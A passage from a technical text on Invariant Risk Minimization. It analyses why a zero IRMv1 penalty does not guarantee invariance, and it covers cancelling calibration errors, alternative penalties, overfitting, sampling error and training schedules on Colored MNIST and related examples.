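The noise level also matters for IRMv1 itself. Kamath and colleagues found that scalar invariance fails in a simplified version of Colored MNIST with two binary inputs and different noise.

The task has a single spurious feature with two possible values, and the training data come with correct environment labels. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, one spurious dimension requires two environments, which is how many Colored MNIST has. Arjovsky and colleagues took their results as a sign that two environments are often enough, even though their theorem requires a number that grows with the number of inputs. In photographs of cows, the grass, sky, light and camera can all vary with the location, which allows misleading combinations of spurious features that are not possible with a single binary color.

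## What a zero penalty does and does not guarantee

If the label noise in Colored MNIST were lower than 25%, a predictor could have an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero in every environment and still rely on color. It could also have a lower IRMv1 objective than a predictor that uses only shape. This is because the penalty tests the effect of rescaling the predictor's outputs, and errors in different outputs can cancel in that test.

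### Calibration and rescaling

A predictor f is calibrated in an environment if the average label among the cases that receive the prediction v is v itself:

Eᵉ[Y | f(X) = v] = v for every predicted value v

For example, if a model gives a group of photographs a 70% chance of showing a cow, 70% of them should show cows.

With squared error, exact invariance is equivalent to calibration in every environment. Let f be its own representation, Φ = f, and let w pass each value on unchanged. As derived earlier, w is optimal in an environment if it assigns to each value the average label among the cases with that value. Passing each value on unchanged is therefore optimal exactly when f is calibrated there. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) use the same identification in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* and credit Wald and others (2021) with proving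 this equivalence.

However, the representation must not contain surplus information. In the three-variable regression, the predictor X₁ is calibrated in every environment, but a classifier that outputs X₁ is not optimal if Φ also includes X₂.

Wu and colleagues show that one can also check calibration on the pooled data by reweighting the examples to resemble each environment. In Colored MNIST, color matches the label in 85% of the pooled training images and in 90% of the images in one environment. To imitate that environment, one gives a weight of 0.90/0.85, or 1.06, to each image whose color matches its label and 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, to every other image. The weights depend on the label as well as the input. A predictor that is calibrated under every such weighting is exactly invariant. The result also holds approximately. For labels between 0 and 1, if the mean squared calibration error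 is at most δ under each weighting, no function applied to the predictions can reduce the risk in any environment by more than 2√δ.

IRMv1's condition is much weaker. Write mᵉ(v) for the average label among cases with prediction v. Sorting the cases by prediction gives

Eᵉ[(f − Y)·f] = Σᵥ Pᵉ(f = v)·v·(v − mᵉ(v))

Each term is the calibration error at one predicted value, multiplied by that value and by the share of cases that receive it. Exact invariance requires every term to be zero, while IRMv1 only requires the terms to sum to zero in each environment. With two environments and a predictor that has four different outputs, IRMv1 imposes two equations instead of eight. An error at v = 0 has no weight, so the zero predictor always passes the scalar test.

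A calibrated predictor always passes, so a non-zero penalty does prove that a predictor is not exactly invariant. A zero penalty proves much less.

### The two-bit problem

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two binary inputs. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ represents the digit and differs from Y with probability α, which is the same in every environment. X₂ represents the color and differs from Y with probability β, which varies across environments. In Colored MNIST, α is 0.25 and β is 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other. In the counterexample, α is 0.1 and the training values of β are 0.2 and 0.25, so X₁ is the more reliable input even in training.

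Because the problem is symmetric, it is natural to look at odd predictors, for which f(−x) = −f(x). They have two free values, a = f(1, 1) and b = f(1, −1). A predictor that ignores X₂ has a = b. For α = 0.1, the penalty is zero if

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1)

The left side is the average of f² and the right side is the average of fY. Both are linear in β, so if they agree at two values of β, they agree at all of them. Comparing the terms that contain β gives 0.8(a² − b²) = a − b, so either a = b or a + b = 1.25. If a = b, the solutions are the zero predictor and the invariant predictor, a = b = 0.8. If a + b = 1.25, there are two more solutions, (a, b) = (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956).

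| Predictor | a | b | Weight on X₂ | Error at β = 0.2 | Error at β = 0.25 | Error at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.246 | 0.300 | 0.322 | 0.607 |
| Invariant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Extra solution | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.331 | 0.302 | 0.335 | 0.765 |
| Mirror image | 0.294 | 0.956 | −0.331 | 0.698 | 0.665 | 0.235 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The errors are mean squared errors. Kamath and colleagues use half the squared error, so their figures are half as large. Their table gives 0.28 for ERM at β = 0.9, but the ERM predictor they print gives 0.304.)

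The extra solution has an error of 0.169 + 0.661β. Its average training error is 0.318, compared with 0.36 for the invariant predictor, so IRMv1 selects it when λ is large. At β = 0.9, its error is more than twice that of the invariant predictor and well above that of ERM. Increasing λ does not help. Kamath and colleagues traced the odd solutions from λ = 0 upward and found that the best one moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the extra solution, relying more on X₂ as λ grows.

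Adding environments does not help either, as long as they differ only in β and the average β stays low, because the extra solution has zero penalty at every β. Among the odd predictors with zero penalty, the invariant one has the lowest training error only if the average β lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. This does not contradict the linear generalization theorem, because the theorem assumes that the label equals a linear function of the stable features plus independent noise, and random sign flips are not noise of that kind.

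The damage in this example is limited to the size of the predictions. ERM, the invariant predictor and the extra solution all have positive a and b, so all three predict the sign of X₁ and are right 90% of the time in every environment. The extra solution's confidence levels are badly wrong, which matters if someone uses the predictions as probabilities but not if they only use the predicted class.

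### How the errors cancel

The table shows the extra solution's calibration for cases with X₁ = 1. Cases with X₁ = −1 have the same numbers with the signs of prediction and label reversed, and the shares include both sets of cases. The last column gives each group's term in the sum that IRMv1 requires to be zero.

| β | X₁ and X₂ | Share of cases | Prediction | Average label | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
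| 0.2 | agree | 74% | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | conflict | 26% | 0.294 | 0.385 | −0.007 |
| 0.25 | agree | 70% | 0.956 | 0.929 | 0.018 |
| 0.25 | conflict | 30% | 0.294 | 0.500 | −0.018 |
| 0.9 | agree | 18% | 0.956 | 0 | 0.164 |
| 0.9 | conflict | 82% | 0.294 | 0.976 | −0.164 |

The predictor is overconfident when the inputs agree and underconfident when they conflict. Scaling all outputs down would correct the first error and worsen the second, and at the current scale the two effects balance exactly. They still balance at β = 0.9, where the predictor outputs 0.956 for cases whose average label is 0. Rescaling cannot reduce the error at this β, but replacing each output with the average label of its group would cut the error from 0.765 to 0.220.

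In the training environments, the same replacement would reduce the error by only 0.002 and 0.013, so the extra solution is close to calibrated in the data the developer has. Sampling error could easily hide the difference.

Logistic loss allows the same kind of cancellation. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, α is 0.05 and β is 0.1 in the first training environment and 0.2 in the second. The extra solution gives the class indicated by X₁ a probability of 99.3% when the inputs agree and 71.2% when they conflict. The true frequencies are 99.4% and 67.9% in the first environment, and 98.7% and 82.6% in the second. In the first environment, the predicted probability is therefore too low when the inputs agree and too high when they conflict, and both errors reverse in the second. Within each environment, the two errors cancel in the gradient that the penalty measures.

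### When extra solutions exist

Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, gave Kamath and colleagues a short derivation of when the extra solutions occur. Any odd predictor in this problem is linear, f = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. Let c = 1 − 2α and d = 1 − 2β, which are the correlations of X₁ and X₂ with the label. The penalty is zero if

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂cd = w₁c + w₂d

For this to hold at two values of d, the terms containing d must match, so 2w₁w₂c = w₂. Either w₂ = 0, which gives the zero predictor and the invariant predictor, or w₁ = 1/(2c). In the second case, the remaining terms give

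w₂² = 1/2 − 1/(4c²)

This has non-zero solutions only if c² exceeds 1/2, which means α is below (2 − √2)/4, or about 0.146, or above about 0.854, where X₁ is nearly always wrong and therefore just as informative. As α rises toward 0.146, w₂ shrinks to zero and the extra solutions merge with the invariant predictor. For logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues put the lower threshold at about 0.077.

Colored MNIST has a noise level of α = 0.25, well above both limits. Kamath and colleagues confirm that the scalar version of IRM selects the invariant predictor at this level, so the weakness does not appear in the original experiment.

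IRMv1 chooses the extra solution only if that solution also has the lower training error. With α = 0.1, the extra solution's error is lower when the average β is below 0.288, and with α = 0.05, when it is below 0.146. In both cases, IRMv1 can choose the extra solution even when the spurious input is less reliable than the invariant one.

The limit of 0.146 applies only to odd predictors. Without that restriction, the result depends on α. With α = 0.2, a predictor that outputs 0.771 when both inputs are 1, −0.432 when both are −1, and 0.546X₁ when they differ has zero penalty at every β. At an average β of 0.15, its error is 0.636, just below the invariant predictor's 0.640, so scalar invariance favors a predictor that uses X₂. The harm is small, since its error at β = 0.9 is only 0.678. For α between 0.25 and 0.5, no predictor with zero penalty has a lower average error than the invariant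 one, whatever the average β.

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether neural networks fail in this way on images. They trained 100 networks per method with squared error and random settings, and they did not use test results to choose the settings. They report that Arjovsky and his co-authors had used test results for IRMv1, picking the network with the highest minimum accuracy across training and test environments. On the original task, IRMv1 still had a much lower test error than ERM. With α = 0.1 and training values of 0.2 and 0.25 for β, the two methods did about equally well.

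IRMv1 had therefore lost its advantage over ERM. The calculation predicts that perfectly trained IRMv1 models would do worse than ERM, but the trained models did not. The predicted failure was clearer in a network that processed the digit and the color separately, especially when the researchers made color the invariant feature and the digit the spurious one. This suggests that ordinary networks often do not reach the solution that minimizes the IRMv1 objective.

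### Penalizing differences in risk

The extra solution's error varies between environments, while the invariant predictor's error is always 0.36, so one repair is to penalize that variation. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) keeps the IRMv1 penalty and adds a second one, the variance of the risks across environments, which Krueger and colleagues tested on Colored MNIST. A very large weight on the second penalty forces the risks to be equal.

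A short calculation shows why this works for squared error in the two-bit problem. If the IRMv1 penalty is zero, the average of f² equals the average of fY, so the error is 1 minus the average of fY. With α = 0.1, that average is a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1), so the error can be the same at two values of β only if a = b. This leaves the zero predictor and the invariant one, and the risk term selects the invariant one. Chen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for squared and logistic loss, for any two training environments with different β, and for every α between 0 and 1 except ½, where X₁ contains no information about Y.

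The proof covers only odd predictors. With squared error, allowing predictors that aren't odd gives a circle of solutions that satisfy both conditions. The invariant predictor has the lowest error on that circle, so the final choice doesn't change.

If the objective is the average risk plus a multiple of the variance, that multiple must exceed about 150 before the invariant predictor scores better than the extra solution. It has to be this large because the extra solution's errors of 0.302 and 0.335 have a variance of only 0.00027, while its average error is 0.042 lower than the invariant predictor's. Chen and colleagues also propose a Pareto-based training method that adjusts the weights automatically, but the results below for both penalties come from an ordinary weighted sum.

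| Method | Test accuracy, original Colored MNIST (%) | Test accuracy, version with α = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 | 73.3 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| Variance of risks | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Both penalties | 65.8 | 81.6 |
| Oracle | 72.2 | 86.5 |
| Perfect shape rule | 75 | 90 |

On the version with less noise, adding the variance penalty raised IRMv1's accuracy by about five points. But the variance penalty alone did slightly better, so it seems to account for the improvement. The two-bit calculation does not explain these differences, since it predicts 90% for ERM and for both solutions. They probably arise because real networks cannot identify some digits with confidence, so the color determines their predictions for those digits.

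Chen and colleagues give a practical reason for keeping the IRMv1 penalty. In a series of Colored MNIST tasks whose training environments became more alike, the variance penalty lost accuracy faster than IRMv1. They attribute this to the variance penalty's gradient, which vanishes as the risks become equal.

A more serious problem is that equal risks are sometimes the wrong goal. In the three-variable regression, predicting from X₁ gives a risk of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other because the label is noisier in the second. The variance of these risks is 25, compared with about 0.0004 for the pooled predictor, which relies almost entirely on X₂. The variance penalty therefore pushes the model toward the spurious feature. For squared error, Chen and colleagues' supporting lemma assumes that the average squared label and the distribution of the invariant features are the same in every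 environment. The two-bit problem meets both conditions, but the regression meets neither. This makes the repair a poor choice if, for example, some hospitals record diagnoses less reliably than others.

### Richer classifiers

Another possible fix is to let w do more than rescale the output. Arjovsky and colleagues expected larger classes of classifiers to rule out more non-invariant predictors with fewer environments.

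It matters what the larger class contains. In the two-bit problem, allowing w to add a constant would change nothing, because labels and odd predictions both average zero. Allowing it to add a multiple of f³ would work. The predictor must then also satisfy

Eᵉ[(f − Y)·f³] = 0

For the extra solution, this average is 0.006 at β = 0.2 and 0.015 at β = 0.25, so it fails. The cube gives more weight to errors in large outputs, so the two errors no longer cancel. An odd predictor with two different non-zero sizes of output can satisfy both conditions only if it is calibrated at each size. The gradient test remains valid because the classifier is a weighted sum of f and f³, and the squared error is convex in those weights.

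The number of conditions needed grows with the number of different outputs, and a neural network may give every image a different output. A flexible network as w would cover more cases, but a zero gradient would no longer guarantee a minimum. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes enforcing invariance for nonlinear classifiers as a completely open problem.

Even a perfect calibration penalty would be small for the ERM predictor in this example. Its outputs are already nearly calibrated in both training environments, and correcting them would reduce the error by only about 0.001 in each. If the penalty were the average of these possible reductions, it would need a weight of about 50 before the invariant predictor had a lower penalized loss than the ERM predictor.

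Checking calibration on real data is also error-prone. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) compares statistical tests of whether a set of inputs has the same relation to the label in every environment. One test grouped cases by the fitted value of a pooled regression, much as a calibration check groups them by prediction. It wrongly rejected the true causes of the label 49.3% of the time. The environments covered different regions of the input space, and cases with the same fitted value could have different inputs, so the test counted differences in the inputs as differences in their relation to the label. The paper's adopted design had error rates between 6.0% and 8.7%.

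### When exact invariance is not enough

Even if a developer could enforce calibration in every environment, the resulting predictor might not be the best choice for new environments, because calibration does not keep the risk constant. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem in which two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone. The predictors 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂ are therefore exactly invariant, but no predictor that uses both inputs is.

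The environments differ in how often X₂ is zero, which happens with probability 1/3 + 2θ. When X₂ is zero, 0.3X₂ predicts zero and has a squared error of 1. Its overall error is 0.94 + 0.18θ, while 0.3X₁ always has an error of 0.94. If θ is negative in all training environments, IRM selects 0.3X₂. As θ approaches its upper limit of 1/3, X₂ is almost always zero and the selected predictor is little better than a constant. A penalty on differences in risk would correctly favor X₁ here, but the same penalty favors the wrong predictor in the three-variable regression. To decide whether to use this penalty, the developer has to know what is likely to change between environments.

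Invariance that is exact across the training environments can also end abruptly outside them. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, a single parameter controls both error rates of the two-bit problem. In the first quarter of its range, β rises from 0 to 0.3 while α stays at 0.1. After that, β stays fixed and α changes. A developer could train on every environment in the first quarter and find that X₁ is perfectly invariant, but its relation to the label would still change in the rest of the range.

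Kamath and colleagues can rule out such surprises if the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter, so their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. If inputs and labels also take only finitely many values, almost any two training environments are enough for exact invariance to extend to the whole family. For scalar invariance, their general proof needs infinitely many training environments, enough to fill part of the parameter's range.

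## Small penalties, overfitting and finite data

Training almost never brings the IRMv1 penalty to exactly zero. A developer cannot tell from a value such as 0.01 alone whether the model is nearly invariant.

### The penalty depends on scale

The representation (X₁, c·X₂) from the derivation of IRMv1 gives an extreme example. With s = 10, c = 0.01 and the classifier (1, 0), the violation of the least-squares equations is only 0.01, while the squared distance to the best classifier is about 8,265. Ignoring the second feature raises the risk from 0.91, for the best combination of both inputs, to 10, for X₁ alone. Neither the violation nor the distance measures this increase of 9.09.

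A single matrix connects the three numbers. The second-moment matrix M = Eᵉ[ΦΦᵀ] describes how large the features are and how they vary together. If u is the difference between the classifier and the best classifier for the environment, then

- the squared distance is uᵀu,
- the excess risk is uᵀMu,
- the least-squares violation is uᵀM²u.

When c is small, one feature is tiny and M has a very small eigenvalue, here about 0.0011. The difference u points almost exactly along the corresponding eigenvector, so each additional factor of M multiplies the result by about 0.0011. The first reduces it from 8,265 to 9.09, and the second to 0.01.

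IRMv1 has a single output, so M is the mean square of that output. With squared error, the penalty in each environment equals 4M times the amount by which rescaling the output could reduce the risk. The penalty therefore depends on the units of the label. If the label is a length, recording it in centimeters instead of meters multiplies the risk by 10,000 and the penalty by 100 million, so λ must be 10,000 times smaller to give the same solution.

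### Penalizing the excess risk

*On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* (Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) proposes the middle quantity, the excess risk, as the penalty. Its method, IRMv2, works only with squared error. Each training step solves least squares on the current features separately for each environment. It then combines the solutions into one shared classifier, weighting each by its environment's second-moment matrix, which gives the same classifier as least squares on the pooled data. The penalty is this shared classifier's excess risk in each environment, and the step updates only the representation.

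The new penalty has the same units as the risk, and rescaling a feature no longer changes it. But this invariance also removes the slope that made the least-squares violation useful. In the example, the excess risk of the classifier (1, 0) is 9.09 for every nonzero c and drops to zero at c = 0, so it provides no gradient for reducing c. With the shared classifier of IRMv2, the summed penalty is 0.0135 for every nonzero c, which is small because the pooled predictor is nearly optimal in both training environments. λ must exceed about 2,080 for keeping only X₁ to give a lower objective than keeping both inputs.

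Khezeli and colleagues had mixed results with IRMv2. On the regression test by Aubin and colleagues, IRMv2 had an error of 0.06 in the least noisy environment, compared with 0.11 for IRMv1, 1.52 for ERM and 0.05 for the oracle. On the cow and camel test, IRMv2 misclassified 45%, 35% and 23% of examples in the three environments, while ERM misclassified 43%, 50% and 42%. Khezeli and colleagues present this as a success on a problem that the other methods failed to solve, but the comparison is hard to interpret because their oracle did no better than ERM. The oracle of Aubin and colleagues made no errors on this test, so something other than the spurious features had apparently gone wrong in training.

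On a version of Colored MNIST, IRMv2 did much worse than IRMv1, the method it was meant to improve. With reversed colors, it reached only 20.9% accuracy, against 63.3% for IRMv1, even when the researchers chose the settings by test results. They also tried keeping the IRMv1 penalty and dividing λ by the smallest eigenvalue of M plus a constant, but this was unstable. On rotated digits, accuracy varied widely between runs, and the average fell from 95.2% to 64.7%.

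### Good behavior only near the training data

A predictor can also have a tiny penalty because it relies on spurious features only for inputs that hardly ever occur in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct such a predictor for their classification model when the inputs are a nonlinear function of the hidden features. They draw a ball around each region where the spurious features of the training environments concentrate. Inside the balls, the representation keeps only the invariant features. Outside them, it keeps all the features, and the classifier uses the spurious ones as ERM would.

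With 100 spurious dimensions, one can choose the balls so that at most about four in a million training examples fall outside. The penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlations are reversed there, the predictor can be wrong on more than 97% of examples.

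Khezeli and colleagues show that the second-moment matrix has a very small eigenvalue in this case too, because the spurious features are almost always zero. But penalizing the excess risk would not help much, because the classifier is already optimal inside the balls, so its excess risk cannot be larger than the loss from the few examples outside them. No penalty computed from the training distribution can reliably detect how a flexible model behaves where that distribution has almost no data.

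### Overfitting removes the penalty

A large network can drive the penalty toward zero on the training data by memorizing the labels. For logistic loss, the derivative in an environment is the average of (σ(f(X)) − Y)·f(X). If the network gives every training example log-odds of m in favor of its correct label, each example contributes −m/(1 + eᵐ), which shrinks rapidly as m grows.

| Log-odds for the correct label | Loss | Derivative | Penalty per environment |
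|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | −0.238 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.033 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | −0.00045 | 0.0000002 |

This calculation does not depend on which features the network uses. A network that recognizes cows by their backgrounds has the same penalty as one that uses their shapes, if both memorize the exceptions. With squared error, a network that reproduces every label exactly has a derivative of exactly zero.

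In Colored MNIST, the ideal shape rule has a summed risk of 1.12 and no penalty. A network that has memorized every label with log-odds of 10 has an objective of 0.04, even at λ = 100,000. Memorization therefore has a lower IRMv1 objective than the shape rule, and once the network has memorized the labels, the penalty has almost no influence on which features it uses for new images. Drawing two separate minibatches does not solve the problem, since both come from the memorized training set.

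One could instead compute the penalty on held-out images. Suppose the memorizing network follows color on new images and remains just as confident. It is wrong on 10% of them in one environment and 20% in the other, so the derivatives are about 1 and 2 and the summed penalty is 5. A memorizing network that follows shape is wrong on 25% in both environments and gets a penalty of 12.5. The held-out penalty mostly measures overconfidence, so it ranks the two networks in the wrong order. Scaling down each network's outputs by its own factor, chosen on held-out data from both environments and applied equally in each, corrects the ranking. The penalty is then 0.015 for color and zero for shape.

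Another remedy is to limit the model so that it cannot memorize, as Sagawa and colleagues did with a strong weight penalty in the waterbird experiment. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* reports that penalty-based approximations of IRM often fail to outperform well-tuned ERM, and overfitting may be one reason.

Sparse versions of IRM limit the number of features the model may use. Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, do this with iterative hard thresholding, which alternates gradient steps with setting all but the largest coefficients to zero. Under standard assumptions, this provably recovers the invariant features without an exhaustive search. They also show that the number of examples sparse IRM needs grows polynomially with the number of invariant features but only logarithmically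 with the total number of features.

### Sampling error

Even a model that doesn't overfit is trained on estimates. Suppose the label disagrees with the shape in 10% of cases in every environment, but the sampled rates are 10% in one environment and 11% in another. The best prediction from the shape then differs between the samples, so the shape no longer satisfies the exact condition. A gap of this size is ordinary with 1,000 examples per environment, because each estimate has a standard error of almost one percentage point. More data shrink the gap but almost never eliminate it.

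The zero predictor always satisfies scalar invariance, and in a finite sample it may be the only predictor that does. Kamath and colleagues show this with three environments in which the shape noise is 25% and the color noise is 10%, 20% and 30%. They imitate sampling error by changing the shape noise to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and changing the color noise by similarly small amounts. Only the zero predictor then satisfies scalar invariance. IRMv1 behaves much as it does in the original environments while λ is small, but it switches abruptly to the zero predictor when λ becomes too large.

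The penalty weight λ therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one. With squared error and the exact probabilities, the shape rule has a lower objective than the ERM predictor once λ exceeds about 20. In the altered environments, the shape rule has a penalty of 0.0002, and its objective is higher than the zero predictor's once λ exceeds about 3,700. The part of the penalty that comes from sampling error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so ten times as much data raises the upper limit on λ about tenfold.

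In the three-variable regression, a small sampling error can move the solution a long way. The two ellipses of scalar invariance touch at X₁ without crossing. Sampling error shifts them slightly, so they either miss each other near X₁ or cross at two points on either side of it. To a first approximation, the coefficient b on X₂ at the crossing points satisfies

b² = ε₂₀ − 2ε₁₀

where ε₁₀ and ε₂₀ are the sample averages of (X₁ − Y)·X₁ in the two environments. Both would be zero with infinite data. With 10,000 examples per environment, the right-hand side has a standard deviation of 0.28. A value of that size gives X₂ a coefficient of about 0.5 instead of zero, and a negative value leaves no solution near X₁. The typical error in b shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much data.

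### What a tolerance means

Kamath and colleagues suggest accepting small violations of invariance, such as an excess risk of up to ε in each environment. They also describe a version by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues that requires the gradient conditions of scalar invariance to hold only approximately, with bounds on the number of examples needed to come close to the infinite-data solution.

A tolerance is useful only if sampling error is smaller than the differences that reveal a spurious feature. In the regression, the best shared classifier on X₁ and X₂ has an excess risk of 0.009 in the environment with s = 10. With 10,000 examples per environment, sampling error gives X₁ alone an apparent excess risk of about 0.001 there, so a tolerance of 0.005 would usually accept X₁ and reject the pair. With 1,000 examples, the apparent excess risk of X₁ is also about 0.009 on average, so no tolerance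 can reliably separate X₁ from the pair.

The choice of ε also depends on what the developer believes causes the differences. If the shape is equally reliable everywhere and the estimates of 10% and 11% differ by chance, the tolerance should shrink as data accumulate. If the shape's reliability really varies by a percentage point between countries, a shrinking tolerance will eventually exclude it. A fixed tolerance would keep the shape, but also any background feature whose reliability varies equally little in training, even if it varies far more elsewhere. The developer cannot tell from the sizes of the differences alone which of these features will remain stable.

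Researchers are still studying how much invariance helps in finite samples. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as underexplored.

### The penalty as total variation

Other work changes how the penalty combines the environments. Total variation measures how much a function changes by adding up the absolute values of its slopes. Engineers use it to remove noise from images because minimizing it smooths small fluctuations but keeps sharp edges. Lai and Wang interpret the IRMv1 penalty as a related measure that adds up squared slopes, where the slopes are the derivatives of the risk with respect to the classifier.

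The interpretation requires several conditions, one of which is that the representation is uncorrelated with the environment, so that the environment affects the risk only through the classifier. Lai and Wang consider this condition reasonable because the representation is supposed to extract invariant features, but it assumes a property that training has yet to achieve.

Lai and Wang's variant replaces the average of the squared derivatives with the square of the average absolute derivative. If the derivatives in two environments are 0.1 and 0.1, both versions give 0.01. If they are 0.2 and 0, the original gives 0.02 and the variant 0.01. The variant therefore puts less weight on a large violation in a single environment. Lai and Wang argue that it encourages a risk that stays constant across groups of environments, much as total variation produces flat regions in an image. But both versions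 are zero for exactly the same predictors, and the variant is never larger than the original, so it also fails to detect a memorizing network or a predictor whose errors cancel.

In their house price experiment, they trained models on houses built from 1900 to 1950, with each decade as an environment, and tested them on houses built from 1951 to 2000. The variant had a mean squared error of 0.442, compared with 0.817 for IRMv1, but ERM also achieved 0.441. In a census task, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, average test accuracy was 83.3% for the variant and 82.3% for IRMv1.

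Lai and Wang also prove that their objective can equal the worst-case risk over all environments only if λ may vary with the representation. The required value is the gap between the worst and the average risk, divided by the penalty. A developer cannot use this formula to set λ, because the worst-case risk cannot be determined from the training data.

Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, try to learn λ during training with a second neural network that takes the main model's parameters as input and outputs λ. Training alternates between adjusting the main model to reduce the total objective and adjusting the second network to increase the penalty term. Whenever the derivatives are not zero, a larger λ increases the penalty term, so training the second network pushes λ upward. The limit on that network's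 parameters or the length of training stops this growth, and a developer still has to choose both.

The paper's convergence theorem guarantees that the parameters converge, but not necessarily to a good solution. The theorem sets the length of step k to 1/kᵖ, with p greater than 1, so the total distance the parameters can travel is finite. With p = 2, for example, it is at most 1.65.

Wang and colleagues report that learning λ improved on the corresponding methods with a fixed λ in nearly all their comparisons. In a simulation with a changing spurious correlation, it raised accuracy in the worst test environment from 85.6% to 88.3% for IRMv1 and from 86.2% to 88.8% for the total variation variant. But Lai and Wang had reported only 68.7% for IRMv1 with the same nominal settings, and this gap between the two papers' baselines is several times larger than the improvement. Wang and colleagues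 also do not include ERM in their results.

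## Training with the penalty

Developers usually train with the IRMv1 penalty weight λ at zero or a small value until the network predicts the training labels fairly well, and then raise λ in one jump, often to 10,000 or more. Krueger and colleagues call this a "waterfall" schedule and consider the timing of the jump critical. On Colored MNIST, the jump worked best after about 100 epochs (passes through the training data), and an exponential schedule did significantly worse. Such settings don't carry over between tasks. For simulated robot control, the same researchers settled on λ = 1, applied after 10,000 updates.

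The jump also makes the gradient much larger, so a learning rate that suited ERM can be far too high. Many implementations divide the whole objective by λ after the jump, while Krueger and colleagues lower the learning rate in proportion. The two methods are equivalent under plain gradient descent. The Adam optimizer, which is common on Colored MNIST, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. A constant factor in the objective therefore cancels after a while, so dividing by λ matters mainly in the steps just after the jump.

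Delaying the penalty is still normal practice. For example, in their 2025 work on total variation, Wang and colleagues started the adversarial part of training only at epoch 2,001.

### Starting too early

A new network has small random weights, so its outputs are close to zero, and a predictor that always outputs zero has no penalty. A large λ can trap the network there. Suppose a model for the three-variable regression outputs t·X₁ and only has to find the right scale, t = 1. Its objective over the environments with s = 10 and s = 20 is

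30·[1 + (1 − t)²] + 2,000·λ·t²(1 − t)²

The risk falls steadily as t rises from 0 to 1, but the penalty is zero at both ends and highest at t = 0.5. At λ = 1, gradient descent from any t below 0.48 ends at about t = 0.015, where the model's predictions are close to zero. From any higher t, it reaches t = 1. This kind of barrier exists for every λ above 0.12. ERM has no such barrier, so training with ERM first moves the model past it.

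Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 theory of how penalties act on small weights, trace irregular behavior in IRMv1 to the penalty's shape. The penalty is proportional to a polynomial that expands to t² − 2t³ + t⁴. If t is the product of two trained weights, these terms are of fourth, sixth and eighth order in the weights, and the sixth-order term is negative. They predict that a feature's influence need not shrink steadily as λ grows and can drop sharply at large λ. Experiments with small networks showed this uneven behavior.

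Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou tested nine methods for generalizing to new environments on Colored MNIST, each with five penalty strengths. None worked from a random initialization. Even with settings chosen by test accuracy, IRMv1 reached only 54.0% test accuracy, compared with 68.9% after ERM pretraining.

### Starting too late

If ERM runs for too long, the network memorizes the training labels and the penalty shrinks toward zero, whatever features the network uses. Krueger and colleagues observed this on Colored MNIST, where long ERM training lowered the IRMv1 penalty even though the objective did not include it.

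*Invariant Risk Minimization* reports the best test accuracy when λ is raised just as memorization begins. To detect that moment, the paper compares accuracy on training images with accuracy on held-out images that have the same average color correlation. A growing gap is a clear sign of memorization here, because no rule based on shape and color can exceed 85% on the training data.

Waiting until then is useful because the network keeps learning the shape features that IRMv1 needs, even while its predictions follow color. Its accuracy with reversed colors fell to about 15% within a few epochs, but its accuracy on gray images continued to improve.

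This rule for timing the jump needs no data from the test environment, but Krueger and colleagues found the pattern in their Colored MNIST runs and had not tested it on another task. When Zhang and colleagues varied ERM pretraining from 0 to 250 epochs, its length affected final accuracy inconsistently, and too much pretraining could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

The size of the penalty is a poor guide to when to stop training. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, several versions of a Bayesian variant of IRM had similar penalties on the Colored MNIST training environments during the last 50 epochs, but their test results differed noticeably.

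### Starting from the right answer

Training can move a network away from the invariant solution even when it starts there, so the difficulty is not only in finding that solution. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images without color, then continued training on the colored images with each method's largest penalty weight (100,000 for IRMv1). Test accuracy drifted away from its starting value under all six methods they show. They suggest that the constraints have spurious solutions or that the penalties are too weak to enforce the constraints.

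Some drift away from the invariant solution is unavoidable. At an exactly invariant predictor, the penalty is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero, however large λ is. The risk still has a nonzero gradient there, because using color would reduce it. The first step from the invariant solution therefore always moves away from it, and the penalty's gradient opposes the drift only after that step. In the regression, the best linear predictor at λ = 100,000 still gives X₂ a coefficient of about 0.05.

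That is too little to explain a large drop in accuracy. Memorization may explain more of the drop, since memorizing the training data lowers the IRMv1 objective even at this λ.

### Building a rich set of features first

Zhang and colleagues propose to separate the discovery of features from the choice among them. Their algorithm, which they call Bonsai, works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM on the pooled data and stop before it overfits.
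2. Divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
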